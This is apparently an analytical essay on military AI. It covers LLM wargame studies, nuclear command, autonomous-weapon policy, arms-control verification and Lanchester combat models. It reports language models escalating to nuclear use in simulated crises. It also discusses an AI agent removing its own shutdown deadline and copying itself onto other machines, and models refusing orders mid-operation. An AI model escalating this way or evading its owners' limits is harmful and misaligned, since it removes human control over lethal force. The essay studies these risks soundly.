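In the simulation, accidents sometimes made a side's nuclear action more extreme than the one it had chosen, and only that side knew it was an accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated a slightly less extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen.

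Models also played against themselves. Two copies of Claude introduced nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the 21 games, or 20 games, so the GPT-5.2 game must have been the exception. Both pairs consisted of machines, so automation alone doesn't explain why one pair escalated and the other didn't.

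A larger test in August 2026 found much less escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Unlike in Payne's experiment, the models answered one question at a time, faced no opponent and had nothing to win.

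Both experiments tested GPT-5.2, as did a third. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to choose the last move in a board game where a nuclear strike would win immediately and the enemy could not retaliate.

| Experiment | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, no score | Under 2% of answers |
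| Payne, no deadline | A long game that rewards escalation | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with defeat approaching | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, and a strike wins at once | 93–100% of runs |

A game has many turns, so it gives a model more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single answer does. That explains part of the difference, but the same model still went from almost never using them to almost always using them, depending on the rules. The language a model was told to reason in also affected some of the other models. In a game it was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs when Touchent told it to reason in English, and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese with the rest of the prompt still in English.

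Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models escalate so readily partly because the strategy books they learn from are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and models learn from those statements but not from the private doubts.

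None of this shows how often a deployed system would escalate. An air-defence battery on a border probably runs much simpler software that doesn't reason about resolve. The games are more relevant to an AI that advises a headquarters. Even there, the instructions, documents and tools around the model could change its behaviour, so Jensen and colleagues want each complete system tested separately.

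The experiments do provide good evidence that a model's restraint in one test may not carry over to another, or even to a repeat of the same question. When Jensen and colleagues put the same crisis question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, it chose both nuclear and non-nuclear options across the five answers. An adviser this inconsistent could escalate or calm a crisis by chance.

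### When machines might keep the peace

Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might be less prone to the emotions that distort human decisions, which could mean fewer wars by mistake. The argument is most convincing when people have seconds to act, as on the *Vincennes*, where a frightened crew misread correct information from the ship's computer. It is less convincing for heads of government. Payne points out that intense fear lay behind Kennedy's and Khrushchev's responses to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a machine that felt no fear might have pressed on.

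Reliable automatic defences could also make leaders more patient. If a ship's guns can stop an incoming missile without waiting for orders, its captain has less reason to attack first on a doubtful warning. This applies much less to automatic weapons that retaliate after an attack.

Losing a drone is also easier to accept than losing a pilot. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the predicted 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Wong's team had wondered whether machines might destroy each other without anyone caring much, but their game escalated until people died, and Wong said it was a different game after that. The argument that unmanned losses are easier to accept is therefore strongest far out at sea or at high altitude, where nobody is underneath.

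The same indifference could make states quicker to shoot at drones. If clashes became ten times as common and each was a fifth as likely to lead to war, the overall risk would double.

Automatic retaliation might deter an attack, because an attacker can't hope that the victim will lose its nerve. Payne cites experimental work by Michael Horowitz and a colleague suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But automatic retaliation can keep the peace only if the enemy knows what triggers it and can avoid triggering it by accident. The border rules above don't meet this condition, because a faulty drone can cross a line without anyone deciding to cross it. The machine must also rarely be wrong. If automatic retaliation cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but added a 1 per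 cent yearly chance of retaliating against nothing, it would make war more likely.

### Nuclear launch

False alarms matter most when nuclear weapons are involved. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov dismissed a warning from a new Soviet satellite system, which had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Ground radar had not confirmed any missiles. Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, because his job was only to report to his superiors. If he had reported the warning as real, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

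Whether a machine in Petrov's place would have started a war, as people often claim, depends on how it was programmed. A program that launched on a satellite warning alone would have done so, but one that also required confirmation from radar would not. The stronger lesson is that Petrov doubted the warning because it showed so few missiles, a reason that was not in any rule.

The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system for retaliation, which it called Perimeter and others call the "dead hand". According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it lost contact with them and its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, it would pass the decision to retaliate to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch rockets that would fly over the country transmitting launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet designers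 considered leaving out the officers but kept them in the version that entered service.

Petrov's false alarm would not have set off Perimeter, because no nuclear weapon had exploded. A system like this may make leaders calmer, because they can wait to see whether a warning is real without fearing that their deaths would prevent retaliation. But it can deter only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet government kept it secret.

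Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons or their use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their wording varies a lot. In May 2026 the United States promised a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia said the same year that human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role". Pakistan supports the principle and urges all nuclear states to endorse it.

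Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Israel doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about how it would fire them. North Korea, by contrast, has a 2022 law on nuclear forces under which a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for those forces. The law doesn't make clear whether a computer would launch the strike or officers would do so on orders given in advance.

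The Arms Control Association says the states have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), it calls the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". That criticism seems fair, because a president who orders a nuclear launch after software has wrongly reported an attack would still be keeping nearly all these promises.

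A government might also break a peacetime promise if it starts losing a war. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Suppose a dead hand has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, or about 0.01 per cent a week. In peacetime, a government that sees almost no chance of a surprise attack on its leaders would be foolish to switch it on. But if it is losing a war and sees a 20 per cent chance that the enemy will kill its leaders this week, 0.01 per cent would seem a small risk to take to make the enemy hesitate.

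But the figure would no longer be right, because bombing and jamming would by then have damaged the sensors and radio links that keep the system from making mistakes. Many experts in an earlier RAND study also feared that an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, corrupting its training data or feeding it false inputs. A losing state would therefore be most tempted to hand over the decision when the machine was least reliable.

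### Stopping a war when communications are cut

Two governments might agree to stop fighting and find that they can't reach their own forces. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their governments had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still at sea. The treaty allowed for such delays. Each side had to return any ship it captured after a grace period, which ranged from 12 days after ratification off much of the North American coast to 120 days in the most distant seas.

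Automated forces could use similar deadlines if every permission to attack expired unless someone renewed it. If a government agreed to a ceasefire at noon, a swarm with a 12-hour permission would stop by midnight, even if it never received the order. An underwater drone with a 30-day permission might keep attacking for a month. Each government would have to tell the other roughly where its remaining active weapons were and how long they could stay dangerous. That information is sensitive, but much less so once both sides want to stop.

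Both sides would also have to turn off their automatic replies, or at least set them to ignore late attacks. Otherwise a swarm that hadn't received the ceasefire order and attacked at six o'clock could trigger the enemy's automatic reply and restart the war. A government that can't reach its forces to change those settings needs to have included an exception beforehand. For example, it could let weapons that lose contact defend themselves but not fire back across the border.

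The main objection to permissions that run out is that an enemy could disarm the force by jamming the renewals. The force could reduce this danger by giving its interceptors much longer permissions than its attack drones, and by letting local officers renew permissions by cable or in person. A state that still feared being disarmed this way would probably choose longer permissions and accept that its war would take longer to stop.

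A recall order is easier to deliver than most military messages because it can be very short. Drones could listen at fixed times for a secret code stored on board before launch, so that the enemy couldn't fake the order. The enemy would also want the message to arrive, so the two governments could agree in peacetime to leave one radio frequency free of jamming for recall codes. A neutral country could transmit the codes if both capitals had lost their transmitters.

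Cyber weapons need a time limit because they don't run out of fuel. Stuxnet had a built-in date in June 2012 after which it would stop spreading. An AI agent that can rewrite its own code might remove such a date, so its owners would need to put the limit somewhere the agent can't change it, for instance in access keys that expire or in the computers it runs on. If the agent had copied itself onto the enemy's machines, its owners might need the enemy's help to shut it down.

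## Does competition force states to give up human control?

The border incident would have ended with one lost drone if both forces had needed an officer's order to fire across the border. But either government might have dropped that requirement for fear that the other would drop it first. According to a common argument about military AI, this fear will push every state to automate, even if all of them would rather not. Whether it does depends on what a state gains and risks by automating.

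### The delegation game

Suppose two states, West and East, each choose either to keep human control, with a person approving every attack, or to automate. The scores are invented. A state gains 6 points if only it has an automated force and loses 10 if only its rival has one, because the harm from losing is greater than the benefit of winning. A state that automates also loses 2 points from accidents and mistaken attacks. If both automate, neither gains an advantage, but each loses another 2 points because incidents can escalate faster than leaders can stop them.

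| | East keeps human control | East automates |
|---|---|---|
| **West keeps human control** | West 0, East 0 | West −10, East 4 |
| **West automates** | West 4, East −10 | West −4, East −4 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, West does better by automating whether East keeps human control (4 instead of 0) or automates (−4 instead of −10). The same is true for East, so both automate and lose 4 points each, although both would have preferred the zero they would get if both kept human control.

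Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure when two conditions hold: each party does better by giving up restraint whatever the others do, and everyone is worse off when all of them give it up. The first condition is doubtful for weapons. Dasdan notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis, writing about arms races in 1978, also described a different game, the Stag Hunt, in which a state prefers restraint as long as it expects the same from the others. Fairly small changes to the scores turn one game into the other.

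| Assumption | Automate alone | Both automate | Keep control alone | What a state should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | −4 | −10 | Automate |
| Accidents cost 7, not 2 | −1 | −9 | −10 | Match the rival |
| Accidents cost 9 | −3 | −11 | −10 | Keep control |
| Automation brings little advantage (worth 1 alone, costs 3 to face) | −1 | −4 | −3 | Keep control |

The second row is the Stag Hunt. Neither side gains by breaking mutual restraint, so it is stable as long as each trusts the other. With these scores, West should automate only if it thinks East is more likely than not to automate, so a false rumour about East's drones could end the restraint. In the last two rows, even a state that distrusts its rival should keep human control, with or without a treaty.

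Better AI makes accidents rarer and automation more useful, which moves states back towards the top row. States that hold back because their software is bad may therefore stop holding back when it improves.

The two states in the game are also equals. If West's AI were so much better that West expected to gain 5 points with both forces automated, it would prefer that outcome to mutual restraint and would reject a ban even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly.

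A state can also make different choices for different parts of its force. Human approval adds a minute to an hour-long hunt for a parked missile launcher, so the bottom row is about right for that job. The top row looks more realistic for attacks on moving targets beyond the reach of a radio link. Ship defence differs from both. Almost every navy already automates it, and few rivals mind, because a gun that shoots down missiles is a threat only to those firing them.

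Rivals also face the choice year after year, which encourages restraint. Suppose each state values next year's points at 90 per cent of this year's, and West secretly automates. It gains 4 points a year until East notices, and from then on both automate and lose 4 a year. Cheating leaves West worse off overall if East notices within six years. If the states are less patient and value next year's points at 80 per cent, East has to notice within three years for cheating to leave West worse off. Dasdan makes the general point that repetition supports cooperation only when players are patient enough and can detect and punish cheating. A state can't punish cheating if it loses a war before noticing it.

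### Policies on paper and weapons in use

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer to bring together the US military's scattered work on drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth presented it as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI targeting. He concluded from the war in Ukraine that an army needs a system built to adapt more than it needs any particular drone. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

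The command doesn't exist yet, and fully creating it requires legislation. A Pentagon memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, set a 4 December deadline for sending guidance to the forces and telling the services to create careers in robotics. Officials have until 31 December to consult Congress about the command's powers and until 7 January to put forward a commander, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass a law in time.

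The mission in the memo is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly, adapt them and win "the cost exchange". This is mostly a decision about resources, although the name suggests that the United States has decided to automate. A force can buy a million drones and still have a person choose every target. Directive 3000.09 permits that arrangement and also permits autonomous weapons, most of which need senior approval.

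Ukraine's stated policy is that a person makes the final decision to strike, but its officials have not treated this as permanent. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous killer drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". Later that year the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had already attacked Russian vehicles on a small scale without human involvement. Even a government that sincerely holds such a policy may not know what every unit and workshop is trying out at the front.

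China has officially supported tighter limits on autonomous weapons than the United States has, though they are looser than they first appear. At UN talks in April 2018, it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition that year covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn to do things beyond what people expect, so it excluded a drone with an off switch. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object to such thresholds because they leave out most of the weapons that armies have or will soon have. China could sign a ban based on its definition without giving up anything it is likely to want.

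Chinese military writing is more enthusiastic about automation than Chinese diplomacy is. The 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and in 2018 an executive at the state arms company Norinco predicted that nobody would be fighting on future battlefields. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who read dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study, found that defence experts were worried about poor data, weak networks and AI that commanders could not trust. The Communist Party also has reason to be wary of weapons that act alone, because it insists on its own control of the army.

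China's systems in service are harder to identify. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list military AI systems using public information from 2019 to 2024, and all three Chinese entries (a drone carrier, a patrol vessel and a language model for command staff) had reached only the demonstration stage. Several of the Russian, Ukrainian, Israeli and American systems listed were in use. This may mean that China is behind, or that an army at peace has less reason to show its systems. Listing a system such as Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that can reportedly choose its own targets, also doesn't establish that its crews let it do so.

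Even activists who want a ban say that drones able to strike independently have been used in some instances but not widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine as an example of competitive pressure, since both sides rapidly made and used more drones while diplomats talked about limits. The war does show pressure to use more drones, but if anything it suggests that competition does not force states to give up human control. Both armies are in a long and desperate war, and jamming gives them a strong reason to let drones choose targets, yet they still mostly have people choose them.

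The most likely explanation is that the software isn't good enough yet, which would put both armies somewhere in the lower rows of the table. Neither army has promised the other anything, and both are building the recognition software they would need to switch.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The reliability of such software was also at issue in the American dispute over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that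 the company accept the new terms by the 27th, and the company refused on the 26th.

Anthropic objected that the best current AI is not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and, without proper oversight, can't be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops. It did not argue that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and said that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

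The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could endanger military operations. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had received before. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. By then the war on Iran had begun, and Claude was reportedly in use. Before the designation, Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by threatening to label Claude a risk while also threatening to use emergency powers to make Anthropic remove the restrictions, which implied that Claude was essential.

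Hegseth had acted under two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the measure "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not punish Anthropic by ordering contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

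On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. In early December, then, the Pentagon's ban on Claude stood under only one of the two laws.

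Both sides have a reasonable point. An army can't depend on a model that might refuse an order during a battle. But a contract that rules out a use in advance doesn't cause a shutdown, and a commander who knows about the restriction can plan around it. If Anthropic is right that the models make too many mistakes, a general should want the same restriction for military reasons alone.

Companies in the dispute also face the same delegation game as states. When the Pentagon will buy only from suppliers that accept any lawful use, a company that refuses loses the business to one that agrees, and the weapons may get built anyway. Anthropic's refusal therefore restrains Anthropic much more than it restrains the United States. The refusal is based mainly on concerns about reliability, so better models would weaken it, just as they would weaken the restraint in the table.

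### The UN talks after November 2026

A treaty could change this competition by obliging both sides to show restraint. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Its members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that a coalition of 50 states had asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for binding rules. The US government largely prefers each state to set its own controls in line with the existing laws of war.

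The conference ran through the last night and ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By the small hours, "protocol" had become "an instrument", with its legal force left open. Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording is as weak as the account suggests.

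The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might fall short. Talks will continue for two more years, and either Russia or the United States can block any binding outcome.

Two states in the prisoner's dilemma should both want a ban that they could check, because it would raise their payoffs from −4 to zero. A state that won't even negotiate probably doubts that anyone could check the ban, or expects to do well in a contest between automated forces. The convention's record fits this reading. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had come to rely on them. These lasers offered little that a rifle didn't, so they were easy to give up. Few generals would find it as easy to give up a drone that can find its target after jamming has cut the radio.

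Campaigners now talk of a treaty outside the convention, like the 1997 landmine ban, which Russia, China and the United States did not join. Such a treaty could shape opinion and bind the countries that joined, but it wouldn't change the incentives for rivals that stayed out.

### Checking whether a person decides

An agreement would also have to deal with weapons that look the same with or without human control. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the same attack drone may switch between waiting for a person's authorisation and letting its AI act, depending on the mission. The camera, motor, radio and perhaps even the recognition software are identical in both modes, which may differ by only one setting.

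A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted. The method worked because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Experts on both sides could check the reading, and the Soviet Union could not quickly convert one missile into the other.

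Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI, since researchers can't yet examine a neural network and give a verdict on its behaviour that other experts would all accept. Human control is also hard to verify because software can be changed after an inspection. If 5 per cent of a large stock of drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who tested 100 at random would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. But the owner could load the software onto all of the drones the day after the inspectors left. An army would also hesitate to show a rival its recognition software, because the rival could study it for ways to hide tanks from it.

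### Insisting on human control in the rival's forces

Debate about human control usually concerns a state's own weapons, but one proposal is for each state to insist that its rival keep people in charge, since each suffers from the other's mistakes. In the border incident, the western state would have been safer if eastern drones had needed an officer's order before destroying its battery, and the eastern state would have been safer if western missiles had needed one too.

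There is a partial nuclear precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States fitted electronic locks to some of its nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without a code. It discussed the locks publicly, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Better Soviet locks were in America's interest because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans.

Those locks didn't make a weapon less effective once its government had ordered its use, but requiring approval for every attack can. In the first table, West gains 8 or 10 points whenever East keeps human control, whatever West does. East will know this, and will see West's demand for restraint as an attempt to win unless West accepts the same rule. The proposal is easier to believe when it covers a few dangerous actions that rarely need to be instant, such as retaliating across a border, and excludes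 air defence.

A rival would have several ways to look for cheating.

| Check | What it could reveal | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the software | A forbidden program on the drone that day | Load it the next day |
| Counting pilots and control stations | A force too large for its crews to direct | Train crews and leave them idle |
| Timing replies to intruders | A two-second reply, too quick for a person | Program the weapon to wait a minute |
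| Listening for radio links in exercises | A swarm that hunts moving targets in silence | Send meaningless signals |
| Taking apart wreckage | Software able to choose targets | Claim that nobody had switched it on |

All five are better at exposing a careless cheat than at ruling out a careful one. The count of crews is probably the most useful in peacetime, because training people takes longer than installing software. If a state had 100,000 attack drones but crews for only 2,000 at a time, its rival could reasonably conclude that a mass launch would be automatic. A state that wanted to reassure its rival could train more crews, and the expense would make this a little more convincing, but it couldn't prove that the crews would be in charge if war came.

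Even perfect evidence that a person had pressed the button would establish only formal control. Outsiders could not tell whether the officer had looked at a photograph or approved forty attacks in a row without reviewing them. States find it difficult to measure how carefully officers review attacks even in their own forces.

Older arms control agreements often avoided this kind of problem with rules that didn't depend on things inspectors couldn't see. Under the SALT II agreement of 1979, once a type of missile had been tested with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. An equivalent rule would treat any drone able to choose its own targets as one that does. Russia and Ukraine would be unlikely to accept it now, since it might cover many of the drones that their pilots use every day. Two states at peace might accept a narrower rule that kept all large armed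 drones at least 50 kilometres from their shared border, whether people or software controlled them. Small drones could still be hidden closer, but a large one flying at 150 kilometres an hour would need 20 minutes to reach the border, which is enough time to telephone the other side and say that it was lost.

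## What happens when an automated force meets a larger one directed by people?

Without a verifiable treaty, a state that keeps people in charge of its weapons may have to fight one that doesn't. If it is richer, it can try to make up for slower weapons with more of them. A simple model gives some idea of how many more it would need, but only as an illustration, because no two such forces have fought a war and some of the model's inputs are guesses.

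### The price of approval in extra weapons

Suppose two forces have identical drones and equally good AI. One is automated. In the other, a person approves each attack, which cuts each drone's kill rate to a fraction *h* of the automated rate. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is its kill rate times the square of the number of drones. If *h* is one quarter, 2,000 human-directed drones have a strength of ¼ × 2,000², or 1,000,000, the same as 1,000 automated ones. The human-directed force needs twice as many drones to match the automated one. Under the linear law, where strength is the kill rate times the number of drones, it needs four times as many.

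An *h* of a quarter is realistic for some jobs and far too low for others. In the earlier air base raid, 20 operators could approve 80 shots while automatic launchers could fire 360 interceptors, so *h* was about 0.22. In the hunt for a parked missile launcher, approval lengthened the search from 62 minutes to 63, so *h* was about 0.98. One extra drone per hundred would make up for that delay.

Automation has its own costs. Suppose a fraction *f* of the automated force is out of action before the battle, because decoys drew its fire, its software failed or its drones shot each other. The two sides then break even when

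*h* × (human-directed numbers)² = ((1 − *f*) × automated numbers)²

Under Lanchester's square law, losing half the automated force cuts its strength to a quarter, which cancels a fourfold advantage in kill rate. The same loss only halves its strength under the linear law, so it cancels only a twofold advantage.

| Kill rate with human approval | Numbers needed, square law | Same, if half the automated force is lost | Numbers needed, linear law | Same, if half the automated force is lost |
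|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.01 times | 0.51 times | 1.02 times | 0.51 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 2 times | 1 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 1 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 1.6 times | 10 times | 5 times |

Smaller losses can also decide the battle. If 1,000 automated drones face 2,000 human-directed ones and *h* is a quarter, the two forces are evenly matched. If a tenth of the automated drones fail before the battle, the human-directed force wins with about 870 drones left.

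An average failure rate can be misleading, though, because drones that run the same program tend to fail together. Suppose the human-directed force has 1,900 drones. An automated fleet of 1,000 drones loses every battle if a tenth of its drones always fail. A second fleet of the same size, with a one in six chance that 60 per cent of its drones fail and no failures otherwise, has the same average failure rate but wins five battles out of six. A general would probably prefer the second fleet, but a government that expected to fight only one battle might worry more about the one in six chance of losing it.

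The model has most of the limits of Lanchester's equations, which *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* describes as covering two isolated forces without reinforcements, with the result fixed from the start. It leaves out terrain, range, surprise and nuclear weapons. It also assumes that a human-directed force that doubles its drones also doubles its crews. Without more crews, the extra drones can absorb losses but add no fire, so even in open sky the force's strength grows only in proportion to its number of drones.

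The value of *h* is not fixed either. *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) argues that an advantage in decision-making comes from designing systems of people and machines that expose uncertainty and adapt faster than the enemy, rather than from replacing military judgment with faster computation. An army can raise *h* substantially without buying anything by approving whole missions instead of single attacks.

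### Adding factories

To say anything about a long war, the model needs production. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) starts from a version of Lanchester's equations in which each side also receives new forces at a steady rate. If A is the automated force, B is the human-directed force, *a* and *b* are their kill rates, and *p* and *q* are their daily deliveries, then

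dA/dt = *p* − *b*B

dB/dt = *q* − *a*A

These equations have a tidy solution. The winner is the side with the larger value of

√(kill rate) × (starting force + T × daily production)

where T is 1/√(*ab*). T is a kind of average of how long one drone on each side takes to destroy one enemy. In a slow war T is long and factories count for a lot. In a fast war T is short and the starting stock decides almost everything.

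Suppose each side starts with 1,000 drones. The automated side makes 10 a day and the human-directed side makes 50, with *h* still at a quarter.

| | Slow war | Fast war |
|---|---|---|
| Time for an automated drone to destroy one enemy | 25 days | 2.5 days |
| Time for a human-directed drone to destroy one enemy | 100 days | 10 days |
| T | 50 days | 5 days |
| Winner | Human-directed side | Automated side |
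| Length of the war | About 115 days | About 3 days |

The two countries are the same in both columns, and so is the handicap from human approval. Only the pace of the fighting differs. The richer, human-directed state therefore has good reason to slow the war down by dispersing, hiding and refusing battle, and the automated state has good reason to attack everything at once. (If the automated state could also stop its enemy's factories with a cyberattack, it would win the slow war too, in about 24 days.)

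### Four kinds of war

The next table gives results without production. The larger force has twice as many weapons. Better AI quadruples a side's kill rate, and human approval cuts a side's kill rate to a quarter. The ratios compare the two sides' strengths under the square law.

| | Same kind of control on both sides | Only the larger force is human-directed | Only the smaller force is human-directed |
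|---|---|---|---|
| Equal AI | Larger wins, 4 to 1 | Dead heat | Larger wins, 16 to 1 |
| Smaller force has better AI | Dead heat | Smaller wins, 4 to 1 | Larger wins, 4 to 1 |

Under the linear law the smaller force wins both of the dead heats.

If both sides have equally capable AI, the larger force should win unless something stops it from using its numbers. In a war lasting days, the outcome depends on how many weapons are ready and within range. The smaller side could still win by catching the larger force split into more than four separate groups and fighting them one at a time. If the war lasts years, the side that starts with fewer drones may end up with more, because the outcome comes to depend on whose factories, power stations and suppliers survive.

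A short war suits a side with better AI but fewer resources, because its rival has no time to copy the AI. If that side has half as many weapons but each is five times as deadly, it wins by 5 to 4. If copying reduces that advantage to three times as deadly, it loses by 3 to 4.

There are reasons to expect a rival to copy a lead in AI. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, reports that open-source models consistently catch up with the best ones within months. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* calls the present American lead in cyber-capable AI temporary. Rendall and colleagues cite others who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. A war lasting years would therefore usually favour the side with more resources, unless the other side's lead in AI grows faster than its rival can copy it.

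If both sides have equal AI and people direct the larger force, the two sides are evenly matched in the model, and small changes decide the outcome. The automated side does best in a sudden mass attack, when needing human approval is the greatest disadvantage. But the first days of fighting are also when an untested fleet is most likely to show a fault that nobody found in exercises.

Both handicaps should shrink over the years, as the human-directed side trains crews, lays cables and learns to give broader orders, and the automated side repairs its software. But the repairs may never be finished, because the human-directed side keeps inventing new decoys. It's hard to say which handicap would shrink faster. The larger side's production is a more dependable advantage, provided that side survives long enough to use it.

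If people direct the smaller force, it can't win an open battle at these odds. It could automate its air defences and keep human approval for slow work such as strikes on fixed targets, where this would put it at little disadvantage. Otherwise it would have to rely on hiding, on allies or on nuclear deterrence.

**Better AI, with human direction on one side.** A state with better AI can lose its whole advantage if its weapons must wait for human approval. In the table, the delay exactly cancels the fourfold lead, and the larger force wins as it would if both sides had equal AI. The table overstates the loss if the better AI is used mostly for planning, where a minute's delay hardly matters. Over a long war, the enemy may copy the better AI and erase the state's lead while the approval delay remains.

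If the larger force is instead directed by people and has the worse AI, it needs four times the enemy's numbers to break even. Its best hope in the first weeks is to avoid a decisive battle. After that, it can copy the better AI, outbuild the enemy or relax its rule on human approval. Relaxing the rule is by far the quickest option.

### The strategy-stealing argument

A more general argument, called strategy-stealing, holds that resources should decide the outcome when both sides have equally capable AI. The name comes from board games. In a symmetric game where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy, because the first player could make a spare move and then use that strategy too.

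Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the idea of strategy-stealing to a future in which people with trustworthy AI hold part of the world's resources and AI systems with other aims hold the rest. If both kinds of AI are equally capable, people can match any strategy that the other systems use to gain influence. Each side's share of influence should then stay close to its starting share of resources, so if people start with 90 per cent of the resources, they should end with about 90 per cent of the influence.

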